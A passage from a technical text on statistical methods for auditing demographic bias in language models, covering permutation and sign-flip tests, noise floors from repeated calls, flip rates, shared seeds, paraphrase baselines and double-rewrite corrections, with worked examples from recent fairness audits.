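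Now suppose she had picked the ten largest gaps in either direction. Flipping their signs would not change which gaps she picked, so all 1,024 sign patterns remain possible, and she can test whether the gaps tend to favour one name without calling the model again. In pure noise, about five of the ten would favour each name. This test would miss a model that favours Emily on some prompts and Lakisha on others, and the sizes of the gaps are still exaggerated.

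The search by Staab and colleagues is harder to condition on. Their judge scores the strength of a bias, but it may well score a difference that fits a stereotype higher than the reverse. Swapping the answers could therefore change which questions the search saves, and the saved questions influence what the writer model produces in later rounds. Conditioning on the selection would require redraws that lead to the same questions, word for word, after up to 20 rounds. Testing on fresh calls is the practical choice for searches like this.

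### Letting a model propose the hypothesis

An auditor may also want to search for the kind of difference, such as more cautious advice for one group. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing a model's responses before and after an intervention such as further training.

Their pipeline groups prompts by topic and splits each group in two. A language model reads about 20 pairs of responses from the first half and proposes a description of how the two versions differ. A second language model reads responses from the other half, without knowing which version wrote them, and scores from 0 to 100 how well each fits the description of one version or the other. A Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the scores, checks whether the description helps tell the versions apart.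 Because there are many descriptions, Pope and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep the expected share of false discoveries among accepted descriptions at or below 5%.

They split the responses by prompt, so that no prompt contributes to both halves. Otherwise near-identical responses to one prompt could be used both to generate a description and to confirm it. For prompts about personality and values, the pipeline produced 135 descriptions per intervention. On average over three runs, 108 passed for a model retrained on another model's reasoning, 41 for a model with ten edited facts and none for a model trained to forget Harry Potter. The result for that last model depended on the choice of prompts. With a different set, which asked for completions about people and other entities, 10 of 50 descriptions passed.

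The same procedure would work for a bias audit that compares two names instead of two versions of a model. The auditor would have to mask the names in the answers, since a scorer could otherwise guess the group from "Dear Lakisha" without using the description. Testing on held-out prompts supports a broader conclusion than rerunning the prompts that suggested the hypothesis. If the auditor split the prompts at random, a difference that reappears is evidence of a pattern across that collection, though not across kinds of prompts missing from it.

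A description can also pass even if some of its details are wrong. Pope and colleagues point out that the descriptions tend to combine several differences, because this makes it easier to tell the versions apart. A description that mentions caution, length and politeness may pass on length alone.

### When a model writes both versions

All the tests so far require the auditor to change the cue without changing the template. She can't do this if she asks a language model to write a question as a man would ask it, and then as a woman would. The second version may be longer, more apologetic or about a different worry. The two versions then have no template in common, so there is no distribution of the cue given the template.

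The auditor can still toss a coin to decide which finished text to send first, and the sign-flip test will give a valid p-value. But its null hypothesis is that the two texts get the same distribution of answers. If the woman's version includes the sentence "I feel overwhelmed" and the man's doesn't, the test may reject because of that sentence, and fresh calls can't separate its effect from that of gender. Even small rewrites can have such side effects, as a later section on medical questions describes.

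The placeholder avoids most of this. The writer model produces one text with a placeholder, an ordinary program fills it in, and comparing the two resulting strings confirms that nothing else changed. Staab and colleagues allow placeholders such as {son/daughter} or {husband/wife}, which sound more natural and leave the surrounding words the same. The tested models can still misinterpret the cue, and in a handful of cases they treated "christian" as the user's first name.

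They also made a second version of the benchmark that uses names instead of explicit labels. GPT-5 reworded each question so that a name would fit naturally, again with a slot, and a program drew the names at random from fixed lists. In this version, the cue is separate from the template and the assignment distribution is known. Average fitness was about 40% lower than with explicit labels. Part of that drop may come from the rewording, because GPT-5 could move the slot and add a little context. To isolate the effect of using names, an auditor would need to put names and explicit labels into the same reworded text.

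## AgentFairBench: an exact test on a model whose answers vary

An audit that fixes all its prompts in advance avoids the selection problems of a search, but the model's answers still vary from one call to the next. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) is such an audit. It covers three decisions: whether to interview a job applicant, approve a loan or escalate an emergency patient. It uses 48 short profiles without names, pronouns or ages, 24 for hiring and 12 for each of the other two decisions. A program produced six versions of each profile by adding names that signal a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. For each version, a model returned a yes-or-no decision and a score, which for hiring runs from 0 to 100.

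The four models were Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and Llama 3.1 8B, which ran locally. Some prompts asked for a direct decision. Others told the model to reason first, to imagine a panel discussion, or to say whether it needed more information. Every decision was a separate call, and the main results use two or three calls per prompt. The whole data set has 7,909 decisions. A later audit, described below, reuses these profiles.

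### Shuffling six names within a profile

The test extends the sign-flip test from two names to six. If names have no effect and the calls are independent, the six scores for a profile are independent draws from one distribution. The scores are therefore exchangeable, so all $6! = 720$ ways of assigning the names to them are equally likely. The test shuffles names only within each profile, so a strong candidate's scores stay with that candidate.

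Morla and colleagues average each group's scores over all profiles and use the highest of the six averages minus the lowest as the statistic. They recompute it for 10,000 shuffles and use the standard p-value formula with the added 1. The p-value is valid by the counting argument for the conditional randomization test. This holds for noise of any shape, even if the noise is larger for some profiles than for others.

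AgentFairBench also reports the *spread*, which is the highest score minus the lowest within a profile, averaged over profiles. Shuffling the names can't test the spread because it never changes it. If a profile's scores are 70, 71, 72, 73, 74 and 75, the spread is 5 whichever name goes with which score. Every shuffle therefore ties with the real data, and $p = 1$ however biased the model is. A count of changed answers in the paired design has the same defect, because swapping the two names leaves the count unchanged.

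An auditor who repeats the calls can get around this by shuffling the names separately within each run of the six prompts and then averaging the runs. The shuffling changes which scores are averaged together, so it also changes the spread of the averages.

### Six scores spread further than two

Morla and colleagues instead compare the spread with the *noise floor*, which is how much a model's answers differ between runs of the same prompt. In an earlier draft, they made this comparison incorrectly. They divided the spread over six names by the average difference between two runs of the same prompt, found a ratio of about 2.4 and took it as evidence of substantial disparity.

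But six draws from a distribution have a larger range, on average, than two. For normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected range is $2.534\sigma$ for six draws and $1.128\sigma$ for two, a ratio of 2.25. A model that ignored names would therefore have looked almost as biased as the draft claimed.

The same problem affects yes-or-no answers. If a model answers yes 10% of the time regardless of the name, two answers differ with probability 0.18, while six answers include both a yes and a no with probability $1 - 0.1^6 - 0.9^6 = 0.47$, which is 2.6 times as high.

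The published version compares the six-name spread with the spread of six draws from the noise in repeated calls. Of 40 combinations of model, domain and instruction, 32 had a spread above the two-run floor, but only 10 had one above the six-draw floor. In the main analysis, two combinations, both with Llama, had a confidence interval entirely above the six-draw floor. The shuffling test found no consistent order among the groups in either, and Llama's answers varied so little there that the floor is hard to estimate.

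### Four hiring results, all in the same direction

The main analysis has 34 combinations. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, the shuffling test rejected the null hypothesis in four, all of them in hiring.

| Model | Instruction | Corrected p-value | Spread divided by six-draw floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | Decide directly | 0.0034 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Decide directly | 0.0051 | 0.79 |
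| Fable | Imagine a panel | 0.0113 | 0.99 |
| Sonnet | Imagine a panel | 0.0416 | 0.90 |

In all four, White male names had the lowest average score. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100. None of the spreads exceeds its noise floor, because a shift of a point or two hardly widens the range of six noisy scores. The same shift can still be distinguishable from noise when scores are averaged over 24 profiles.

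The effect on decisions was larger in one case, when Sonnet decided directly. It advanced 50.0% of candidates with White male names and 64.6% of those with Black female names. None of the newer models in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues clearly favoured White names either.

The number of rejections depends somewhat on the correction. Morla and colleagues changed which tests the correction covers after seeing that their original plan would count overlapping data twice. The original plan would have given six rejections, and a stricter correction gives three.

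The evidence for the direction is weaker than the p-values suggest, because the test checks only whether the groups differ, not which one is lowest. Morla and colleagues point out that White male names came last both in the original 12 hiring profiles and in 12 that they added later. They give this a p-value of 0.028, which is $1/6 \times 1/6$. That would be right if they had predicted in advance which group would come last. The chance that the same group comes last in both sets, whichever group it is, is 1/6. Both sets also drew on the same pool of names, so the model's reaction to a few names could recur in both.

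### The order of the calls

Morla and colleagues made the calls in a fixed order that did not depend on earlier answers, which rules out adaptive selection. But they did not randomize the positions of the names, so the test relies on the assumption that the model's noise is independent and has the same distribution in all six calls for a profile.

With a fixed order, an effect of position can look like an effect of the name, just as it can when Emily always runs first in the paired design. In the paper's simulations with 24 profiles and two calls per prompt, the test had 66% power to detect a shift of half a noise standard deviation in one group. If a position in the sequence caused a shift of that size and the same group always occupied it, the false alarm rate would also be 66%. Nothing in the paper suggests this happened, but the data can't rule it out.

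Randomizing the order would remove the assumption without adding any prompts. For each profile, the auditor draws one of the 720 orders and runs the six prompts in that order, in separate conversations. The argument for the coin toss in the paired design then applies to all six positions. Suppose the provider updates the model after the third call and all later scores fall by 5 points. In the fixed order, the same three names could get the lower scores every time. In a random order, each name has an even chance of coming before or after the update, and the shuffles distribute the lower scores among the names in the same way.

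Model updates can also affect the noise floor. The hiring data for Haiku combine calls from June and August 2026, and the August records list only the model's tier, not its exact version. If Anthropic changed the model between those months, the change would have affected all six names, but it would also have made the repeated calls vary more than calls made on one day.

### How often a model disagrees with itself

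Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured the noise floor for a simulated clinical agent, a language model that handles a patient in several steps, from triage to prescribing. They ran each of 16 invented cases ten times, unchanged, and recorded six yes-or-no outcomes. With Haiku, two runs of the same case disagreed 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled substances, for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and the two smallest models of known size had the lowest and highest rates.

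An auditor therefore has to measure the floor for her own model, task and settings. Setting the temperature to 0 may not remove it. At that setting, three of four models on a local machine gave the same answers in all five runs, but the fourth model's answers still differed between runs 2.7% of the time. For gpt-oss-20b, hosted by an outside provider, the rate fell from 10.0% to 2.4%. In AgentFairBench, repeated calls to Llama at temperature 0 returned the same score 97.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for Haiku at its provider's settings.

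Temperature 0 also changes what the audit measures. The model then always picks the likelier answer, so a name that raises the probability of a yes from 49% to 51% changes the decision every time. At ordinary settings, the same name raises the approval rate by only two percentage points. Bellibatlu and colleagues advise auditing a system at the settings its users get.

### Why a count of changed answers is a weak test

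Many audits report a *flip rate*, the share of counterfactual pairs in which the answer changes. Suppose a model approves a résumé with probability $p$ under Emily's name and $q$ under Lakisha's. With one call for each, the answers differ with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Two calls with Emily's name differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two with Lakisha's with probability $2q(1-q)$. Subtracting the average of these two floors from the flip rate gives

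$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2.$$

If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, the flip rate is 0.50 and the average floor is 0.49. A difference of ten percentage points in the approval rate puts the flip rate only one point above the average floor. An auditor who measured the floor for Emily alone would get 0.50 and see no excess. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the flip rate is 0.46, which is below Emily's floor of 0.48.

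A signed test uses the direction of each change. If the probability of a yes is 0.5 for Emily and 0.6 for Lakisha, only Lakisha gets a yes in 30% of pairs and only Emily does in 20%. The difference between these shares is ten percentage points, the full size of the effect. For 80% power at the 5% level, a signed test needs about 390 pairs, while a test of whether the flip rate exceeds the floor needs about 19,600, even if the auditor knows the floor exactly.

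The square also matters when reading published flip rates. In an audit of systems that grade call-centre staff, *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) reports that deepseek-r1 changed 10.88% of its answers when the prompt changed and 9.00% when it did not. If the 9.00% were the average floor for yes-or-no answers under both versions of the prompt, the excess of 1.88 points would correspond to a typical difference of about 14 percentage points in the probability of a yes, since $\sqrt{0.0188} \approx 0.14$.

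A signed test can miss effects that cancel. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated 300 cases with one call per version. When the descriptor raised the probability of a yes by ten points in every case, the signed test rejected the null hypothesis 94% of the time. When it raised the probability in half the cases and lowered it in the other half, the test rejected only 5% of the time. To find such effects, an auditor can run each version several times, square the difference between the two approval rates on each template and add up the squares. Shuffling the names among all the calls for a template then gives a valid p-value if the calls are independent or in random order.

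### Repeated calls are not extra templates

Suppose an auditor runs both versions of six résumés 50 times each. If the calls are independent, she can give the sign-flip test all 300 pairs, and the p-value is valid for the null hypothesis that the name has no effect on any of the six. But a rejection is evidence only that the name affects at least one of those six résumés. If the model clearly favours Emily on four of them and Lakisha on two, the test will probably, and correctly, reject the null hypothesis. But even if the model were equally likely to favour either name on each résumé, it would favour Emily on at least four of six about a third of the time, so the result is little evidence that the model favours Emily on résumés in general.

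For a claim about résumés in general, she should reduce each one to an average difference and flip the signs of the six averages. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is then $2/64$, or 0.031, however often she repeats the calls. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, faced this limit with six patient cases. No result from those cases could be significant after their correction for seven comparisons, so they relied mainly on another 50 cases.

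The test becomes invalid if the repeats are not independent. Some software stores answers and returns them when it receives the same prompt again. One pair in which Emily leads would then become five identical pairs, and the one-sided p-value would be 1/32 instead of 1/2. The noise floor would appear to be zero, so the auditor would attribute every changed answer to the name.

### Shared random seeds

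A model that samples its answers uses random numbers to pick each word. Some providers let the user set a *seed*, which fixes those numbers. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, gave two models the same random numbers so that neither would have better luck. The average difference between their scores stays the same, but its variance changes:

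$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{separate}) = \mathrm{Var}(\text{shared}) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\text{the two scores with shared numbers}).$$

If the two scores tend to rise and fall together, the difference between them is less noisy. In their experiments, shared random numbers cut the number of samples needed by up to 75%, and the reduction was largest for very similar models.

Two prompts that differ only in a name should also produce similar word probabilities, so sharing random numbers could help a bias audit. With the earlier approval rates of 0.5 and 0.6, one-word answers and a common type of sampler, half of all pairs differ when the two prompts use separate random numbers, and the differences go in both directions. When the prompts share random numbers, only 10% of pairs differ, and Lakisha gets the yes in all of them. A signed test then needs about 80 pairs instead of 390. But it would be misleading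 to compare this 10% with a noise floor from runs with different seeds, which would be 49%.

Shared seeds also weaken the guarantee when the outputs are scores. Suppose both names get a 5, 6 or 7 with equal probability. With a shared seed, Lakisha could get a 6 whenever Emily gets a 5, a 7 whenever Emily gets a 6, and a 5 whenever Emily gets a 7. Lakisha would then score higher in two pairs out of three, and a test that counts how often each name scores higher would eventually reject the null hypothesis even though the two distributions are identical. Yes-or-no answers avoid this problem because, if both names have the same probability of a yes, a pair where only Emily gets a yes is as likely as one where only Lakisha does, however the random numbers link the answers. For both kinds of output, the auditor should use a new seed for each template, or one unusual seed could push many pairs in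 the same direction.

Providers don't always honour a seed. Young and Matthews could not set one for Claude Haiku 4.5 through Google's service, and setting one had no effect on another hosted model. To check the other models, they compared how often the answer changed between identities with the same seed and with different seeds. If the seed works, the answer should change less often with the same seed. They also recorded the time of every request, because hosted models can change without notice.

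### When the model remembers earlier names

Some systems keep a memory between conversations, so a score may depend on names from earlier in the audit. Suppose an auditor runs two pairs and tosses a coin to order the names in each. A pair's names don't affect its own scores. In the first pair, the earlier call scores 2 points higher than the later one. In the second pair, the earlier call scores 1 point higher if Emily came first in the first pair, and 6 points higher if Lakisha did. The table shows Emily's lead in each pair for the four equally likely outcomes.

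| First pair | Second pair | Sign-flip p-value | Wealth after two bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +1 | 1/4 | 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32 |
| +2 | −1 | 1/2 | 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 |
| −2 | +6 | 1/2 | 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 |
| −2 | −6 | 1 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |

These are the same differences as in the earlier audit where the auditor picked a steady or an erratic résumé after seeing who led, so the p-value is again 1/2 or less in three cases out of four. The sign-flip test swaps the names in the first pair and keeps the second pair's scores fixed, but with this memory a swap would have changed those scores. Any test that redraws the whole list of names while holding all outputs fixed has this problem.

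The last column shows the wealth of an auditor who, after each pair, multiplies it by 1 plus a tenth of Emily's lead. The four results average exactly 1, so the bets are fair. As in the derivation for betting tests, the first pair's result is already fixed by the second toss, so only the new toss has to be fair.

Memory *within* a pair would invalidate even this test. If the model gave lower scores to whoever came right after Emily, Lakisha would lose points whenever she went second, but Emily would not. The bets would then favour Emily even though a candidate's own name had no effect. The single-run betting test avoids this problem because it uses one call and one new name at a time.

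### One pair of prompts, many samples

An auditor may care about a single prompt, such as the one a company uses for all its applicants. Rauba and colleagues designed their test for this case, and it works with free text.

1. Run the original prompt $k$ times and the changed prompt $k$ times.
2. Turn every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and use these to compute the similarity between answers.
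3. Collect the similarities between pairs of original answers, and those between original and changed answers.
4. Measure how far apart the two collections are with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions.
5. Shuffle which $k$ of the $2k$ answers count as original, repeat steps 3 and 4, and compute the p-value as usual.

The test must shuffle the answers rather than the similarities, because each answer is used to compute many similarities, which makes them correlated. As in AgentFairBench, running the calls in random order removes the need to assume that the model stays stable.

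Rauba and colleagues tried the test on a medical question, adding an instruction to act as a doctor, a comedian or one of six other characters. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the eight comparisons with medical roles was significant at the 5% level, while five of the eight with other roles were. For seven smaller models, 7 of 28 comparisons with medical roles and 6 of 28 with other roles were significant. Rauba and colleagues conclude that the smaller models are less robust. But with 72 separate tests, three or four would be significant on average even if no role had any effect.

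An auditor should also compare the size of the divergence with the values obtained after shuffling, not with zero, because a divergence of 0.2 can arise without a detectable change in meaning. For GPT-4, the four medical roles gave divergences from 0.20 to 0.25, and none were significant.

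## Patient gender in medical questions: what else a prompt edit changes

A language model can change its answer because of a small wording change unrelated to any protected attribute. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured this on 919 multiple-choice medical questions, chosen so that the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. In one edit, they swapped every gendered term, such as "he" for "she". In another, they kept the gender and had GPT-5.2 paraphrase part of one randomly chosen sentence. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers after the gender swap and 14.1% after the paraphrase, a difference that could easily be chance ($p = 0.27$). A 70-billion-parameter version changed 7.4% after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase ($p = 0.04$).

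### Every edit is a compound treatment

An auditor who changes a patient's gender in a text must choose how to word it, for example as "male", "a 45-year-old man" or only "he", and the model may respond differently to each. Yang and colleagues therefore call every such edit a *compound treatment*, a term from causal inference for an intervention that changes other things along with the variable of interest. "The effect of gender" is a single number only if all the wordings have the same effect, an assumption known as *treatment variation irrelevance*.

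In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) found a case in which wording seems to have had an effect on its own. They translated requests for advice into African American English and asked each model to guess the user's race. One model, OLMo2-7B, never guessed that these users were Black, yet the dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other two models' advice. A model's stated guess is only a rough guide to what it has inferred, but there was no sign that OLMo2-7B had linked the dialect to race.

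The null hypothesis of the conditional randomization test is false if *anything* about the edit matters. Suppose a model recommends a clinic visit slightly more often when an ache is "fairly" intense than when it is "somewhat" intense, and its different reactions to "she" and "he" are just as arbitrary. Rejecting the null hypothesis is then correct, and the false alarm rate is still at most 5%. But the auditor would be wrong to report that the model treats women differently because they are women.

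### Comparing the swap with a paraphrase of the same size

Yang and colleagues propose comparing the gender swap with a harmless edit of about the same size, because larger paraphrases change more answers. When they raised the share of altered tokens from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers on one triage question rose from 6% to 14%.

For each prompt, they count the tokens that the gender swap changes and ask GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changes the same share of tokens, within half a percentage point. GPT-5.2 gets up to 50 attempts, with feedback after each. If none is close enough, they generally take the closest one that doesn't exceed the target.

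They then measure how far each edit moves the model's output.

| Measure | What it compares | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Whether the answer changed | Bootstrap |
| Mutual information, phi coefficient | How well the old answers predict the new ones | Bootstrap |
| Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergence | The probabilities of the possible answers | Paired t-test |
| Regression coefficient | The direction and size of the shift | t-test |

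The two divergences use the model's own probabilities, so they register a drop from 95% to 85% for "yes", which leaves the likeliest answer unchanged. For probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M$, they are

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_k P(k)\log\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}, \qquad \mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\|M) + \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\|M).$$

For each prompt, the t-test subtracts the divergence caused by the paraphrase from the divergence caused by the gender swap. Its null hypothesis is that this difference is zero or negative on average. The bootstrap resamples the prompts with replacement 1,000 times, and its p-value is the share of resamples in which the swap has no larger effect than the paraphrase. In simulations, tests based on divergences had far more power than tests based on changed answers. The tests rejected a true null hypothesis 4.3% of the time on average,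 and at most 7.5% in any one setting.

### Reanalysing a medical triage study

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared how language models and medical students answered the same triage questions. Changes to the patient's gender and the writing style affected the models' answers more than the students', which raised concerns about bias.

Yang and colleagues reanalysed 100 of the patient descriptions with two Llama 3.1 models. Each description had four edited versions: one with the gender swapped, one with it removed, one with hedging words and one with expressive language such as "wow" and "really". The models answered whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in and whether they needed resources such as lab tests. Comparing the edits with the paraphrase baseline on five measures gave 120 tests. After a correction for multiple tests,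 none of the 60 gender tests was significant, while five of the other tests were, all for expressive language on the smaller model.

These tests could have missed a moderate effect. If about 10% of answers change after either edit, and the changes are independent, the flip rates must differ by about 11 percentage points for the test to have an even chance of rejecting at the corrected level. The reanalysis undermines the claim that gender explains the models' instability, but the models may still be less stable than people, as originally found, because nobody showed the paraphrases to the medical students.

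Yang and colleagues also ran an exact permutation test on the same descriptions, with no paraphrases. They drew ten answers to the original and ten to the edited version, and shuffled the twenty. This tests only whether the edit has more effect than the noise floor, the variation between identical runs. The test rejected the null hypothesis in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, including the gender swap on two of three questions for the larger model. In 12 of those 14, no measure was significant when the edit was compared with a paraphrase. The two analyses use different statistics, so the change of baseline may not fully explain the difference in results. The larger model therefore responds to the gender swap, but not detectably more than to a paraphrase.

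### Pain treatment and occupational biographies

An earlier study found that GPT-2 Large, an old, small model, was more likely to deny pain treatment to some groups, especially Asian men. Yang and colleagues repeated the study with 50 patient cases and all 28 pairings of eight groups defined by race and gender. Five pairings differed significantly after correction. In four of them, a paraphrase of matching size also significantly changed the probability of denial.

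They take this as a reason to doubt that race caused the differences. But two significant results don't show which effect is larger or whether the effects go in the same direction. In their regression, which compares the effects directly, race had no significant effect relative to the paraphrase in GPT-2 Large or in two newer models.

The same regression did show a gender effect in short professional biographies. Yang and colleagues took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, and asked two Qwen3 models which of the two jobs each person had. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. If the model was undecided about a biography, that change would reduce the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%.

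Few biographies had log-odds near zero. The standard deviation was about 15 to 20, so a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer. The larger model's flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher after the gender swap than after the paraphrase.

The balanced design makes this result more convincing. Half of the edits changed a biography from male to female and half from female to male, so if editing in either direction moved the model towards "professor", that shift would cancel in the regression. If every original were about a man, the shift would not cancel, because every female version would also be an edited one.

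### What the paraphrase comparison can miss

Two prompt edits can change the same number of answers but differ in the direction of those changes. Suppose an auditor asks a model whether each of 1,000 patients should see a specialist. A paraphrase changes 140 answers, 70 from yes to no and 70 from no to yes. Changing the patient from a man to a woman also changes 140 answers, but 110 go from yes to no and only 30 from no to yes. Both edits have a flip rate of 14%, but the second result is almost seven standard deviations from an even split.

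This matters for another reanalysis, of DiscrimEval, a benchmark of decisions about people. On the larger Llama model, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a favourable decision by an average of 1.00 over 70 scenarios. None of the 14 demographic changes was significant against the paraphrase. But those tests compared only the size of the changes or the consistency of the answers, so they could not distinguish one-unit shifts in the same direction from one-unit shifts in random directions.

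A model that reacts strongly to any change in wording can also pass the comparison more easily. In the diagnosis experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model changed twice as many answers after the gender swap as the 70-billion-parameter model, but only the larger model differed significantly from its baseline. Yang and colleagues explicitly test whether a model is *especially* sensitive to an attribute, but a patient whose diagnosis depends on a pronoun has reason to object even if a synonym would also have changed it.

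The results also depend on the choice of paraphrase, for which no standard distribution exists. In one of the paper's examples, the matched edit changes a "somewhat intense ache" to a "fairly intense ache", which arguably makes the symptom worse. Yang and colleagues point out that if paraphrases alter the meaning, the targeted edit needs a larger effect to count as significant. Using a different kind of control can also change the result. Expressive language had significant effects on the larger Llama model when the control was an added sentence about a family member coming to the appointment, but not when it was a matched paraphrase. For edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came close to the target size, and the rest were too small. This makes the five significant results for expressive language somewhat less secure.

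The auditor could reduce this arbitrariness by writing down a distribution of harmless edits, which Yang and colleagues suggest as future work. She might draw 19 one-word edits at random for each patient description. If the gender swap were another draw from that distribution, it would have a larger effect than all 19 at most one time in twenty. The result would still depend on the distribution she chose, but others could inspect it.

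The t-tests and the bootstrap also treat the prompts as a random sample. If the auditor keeps only the questions on which the gender swap changed the answer, the swap's flip rate is 100% by construction and will be higher than that of almost any paraphrase. After an adaptive search, she needs new model calls for both the gender swap and the paraphrase.

### Drawing the wording at random

The auditor can also randomize the wording. She writes twenty ways to state a patient's gender, each in a female and a male version. For every call, she tosses a coin to choose the gender and draws one of the twenty phrasings at random. The invented example below uses two phrasings and shows how often the model recommends a clinic visit.

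| Phrasing | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| "a 45-year-old woman / man" | 60% | 50% |
| "45F / 45M" | 50% | 60% |
| Average | 55% | 55% |

If she treats the phrasing as part of the template, the null hypothesis is false, because gender matters within each phrasing. If she instead ignores the phrasing when she computes the statistic, it becomes one more source of random variation in the output. With $K$ equally likely phrasings, the null hypothesis is then

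$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K P(Y=y \mid \text{woman}, k, z) = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K P(Y=y \mid \text{man}, k, z)$$

for every output $y$ and template $z$. This is true in the example. The p-value is exact for this weaker claim, since the output on its own gives no information about the gender, and the original proof applies. She must draw a new phrasing for every call, including the two calls of a pair. If she drew one phrasing and used it throughout, she would be testing that phrasing.

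The weaker hypothesis can still fail because of wording, and names raise the same problem. Suppose the wording of each version shifts the model's approval rate by a random amount with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Wording alone then produces a typical gap of 5.7 points with one phrasing per gender and 1.3 points with twenty, which a large enough audit would still detect. To make a claim about phrasings in general, she should compute the average difference for each phrasing and run a sign-flip test on those twenty numbers, which assumes that wording effects are equally likely to favour either gender.

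She may also want to test only the claim that gender has no effect *on average* over all patients. *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (2018) reports that some randomization tests raise false alarms too often when testing this claim, even in large samples. *Randomization Inference* (2024) addresses this by dividing the estimated effect by a suitable standard error, in the real data and in every redraw. The test remains exact for the claim of no effect at all and becomes approximately correct, in large samples, for the claim of no average effect.

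The auditor also has to choose how to treat the words that surround the feature being tested. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) defines the *isolated effect* of a feature as its average effect when the rest of the text has the same distribution with and without it. The *natural effect*, which *Text-Transport* (2023) estimates, also includes the effect of the language that usually accompanies the feature. Changing only the gender word in a shared set of phrasings is a way to estimate the isolated effect. Messages that women and men really wrote would give the natural effect, including the effect of differences in style and complaints.

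A pooled result can also hide disagreement between cues. Tonneau and colleagues compared names, explicit labels and earlier conversations as signals of gender, for three models and three kinds of advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and advice, at least two cues gave clearly opposite gender gaps. They recommend reporting results for each cue separately.

### Rewriting twice

Changing some attributes, such as tone, requires rewriting the whole text. Auditors often use a language model for this, and the model may change more than they asked for. MedPerturb used Llama-3-8B even for its gender swaps, with an instruction to make "no other changes".

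Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, developed a correction for studies of reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. When GPT-4o rewrites a text to change one attribute, it also corrects typos, so comparing the original with the rewrite mixes the effects of the two changes. They therefore rewrite the text again to restore the original attribute and compare the two rewrites, since both have been through GPT-4o.

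One of their examples is a film review full of typos that starts with a vowel. The reward model scores it −7.6. GPT-4o rewrites it to start with a consonant and also fixes the typos, and the score rises to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrites it again to start with a vowel, the score stays at −5.6. An opening vowel appears to lower the score by 2 points if we compare the original with the first rewrite, but appears to have no effect if we compare the two rewrites.

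For a text $y$ that has the attribute, the estimate is

$$\delta = R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)),$$

where $R$ is the score and $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ rewrites $y$ to have attribute value $w$. Reber and colleagues prove that the average of these differences is an unbiased estimate of the attribute's effect under two main assumptions. The unwanted changes must have the same distribution whichever way the model rewrites, and their effect on the score must simply add to that of everything else. The expected contribution of the unwanted changes is then the same in both terms and cancels. In an experiment with typos added only to reviews that start with a vowel, the double rewrite correctly gave an effect near zero, while the single rewrite gave a bias that grew with the number of typos.

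The method doesn't remove errors that depend on the direction of the rewrite. If a model adds apologies whenever it writes as a woman, the female version has them in both comparisons. Errors that build up with each rewrite are less of a problem. If the second pass raises the score by an extra $d$ points, the estimate is $d$ too high for texts that began with the attribute and $d$ too low for the others, so the errors cancel in a set with equal numbers of both.

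An unbiased average doesn't make a test of gender exact, because leftover differences in wording can still affect the outputs for any single pair of rewrites. If the auditor accepts the assumptions, she can apply a large-sample test to the average over many texts.

Later studies have used or extended the idea. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) follows the RATE protocol to make pairs of responses that differ in, for example, how much jargon they contain, and compares reward models' preferences with people's. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) steers a model's internal features to generate the variation, then uses a statistical adjustment to separate the treatment from the rest of the text.

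Both of RATE's assumptions require the rewriting to preserve the facts. Priest (2026) checked this in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, an audit of consumer complaints rewritten in the styles of different social groups, with instructions to preserve every fact. One language model flagged 3.3% of a sample of the rewrites for changes that could affect the decision, and another flagged 11.7%. Two styles of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3% of the time, while the average gaps between groups were at most half a percentage point. With gaps that small, even a few altered facts could matter if they were more common in one group's style.

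## Pain treatment and patient names: testing race or testing particular names

Replacing only the name in a prompt avoids the factual changes that rewriting the prompt can introduce. But each name has its own associations, and a model may react to one name on the list rather than to race. Young and Matthews found a possible case of this in their audit of pain treatment, published in November 2026.

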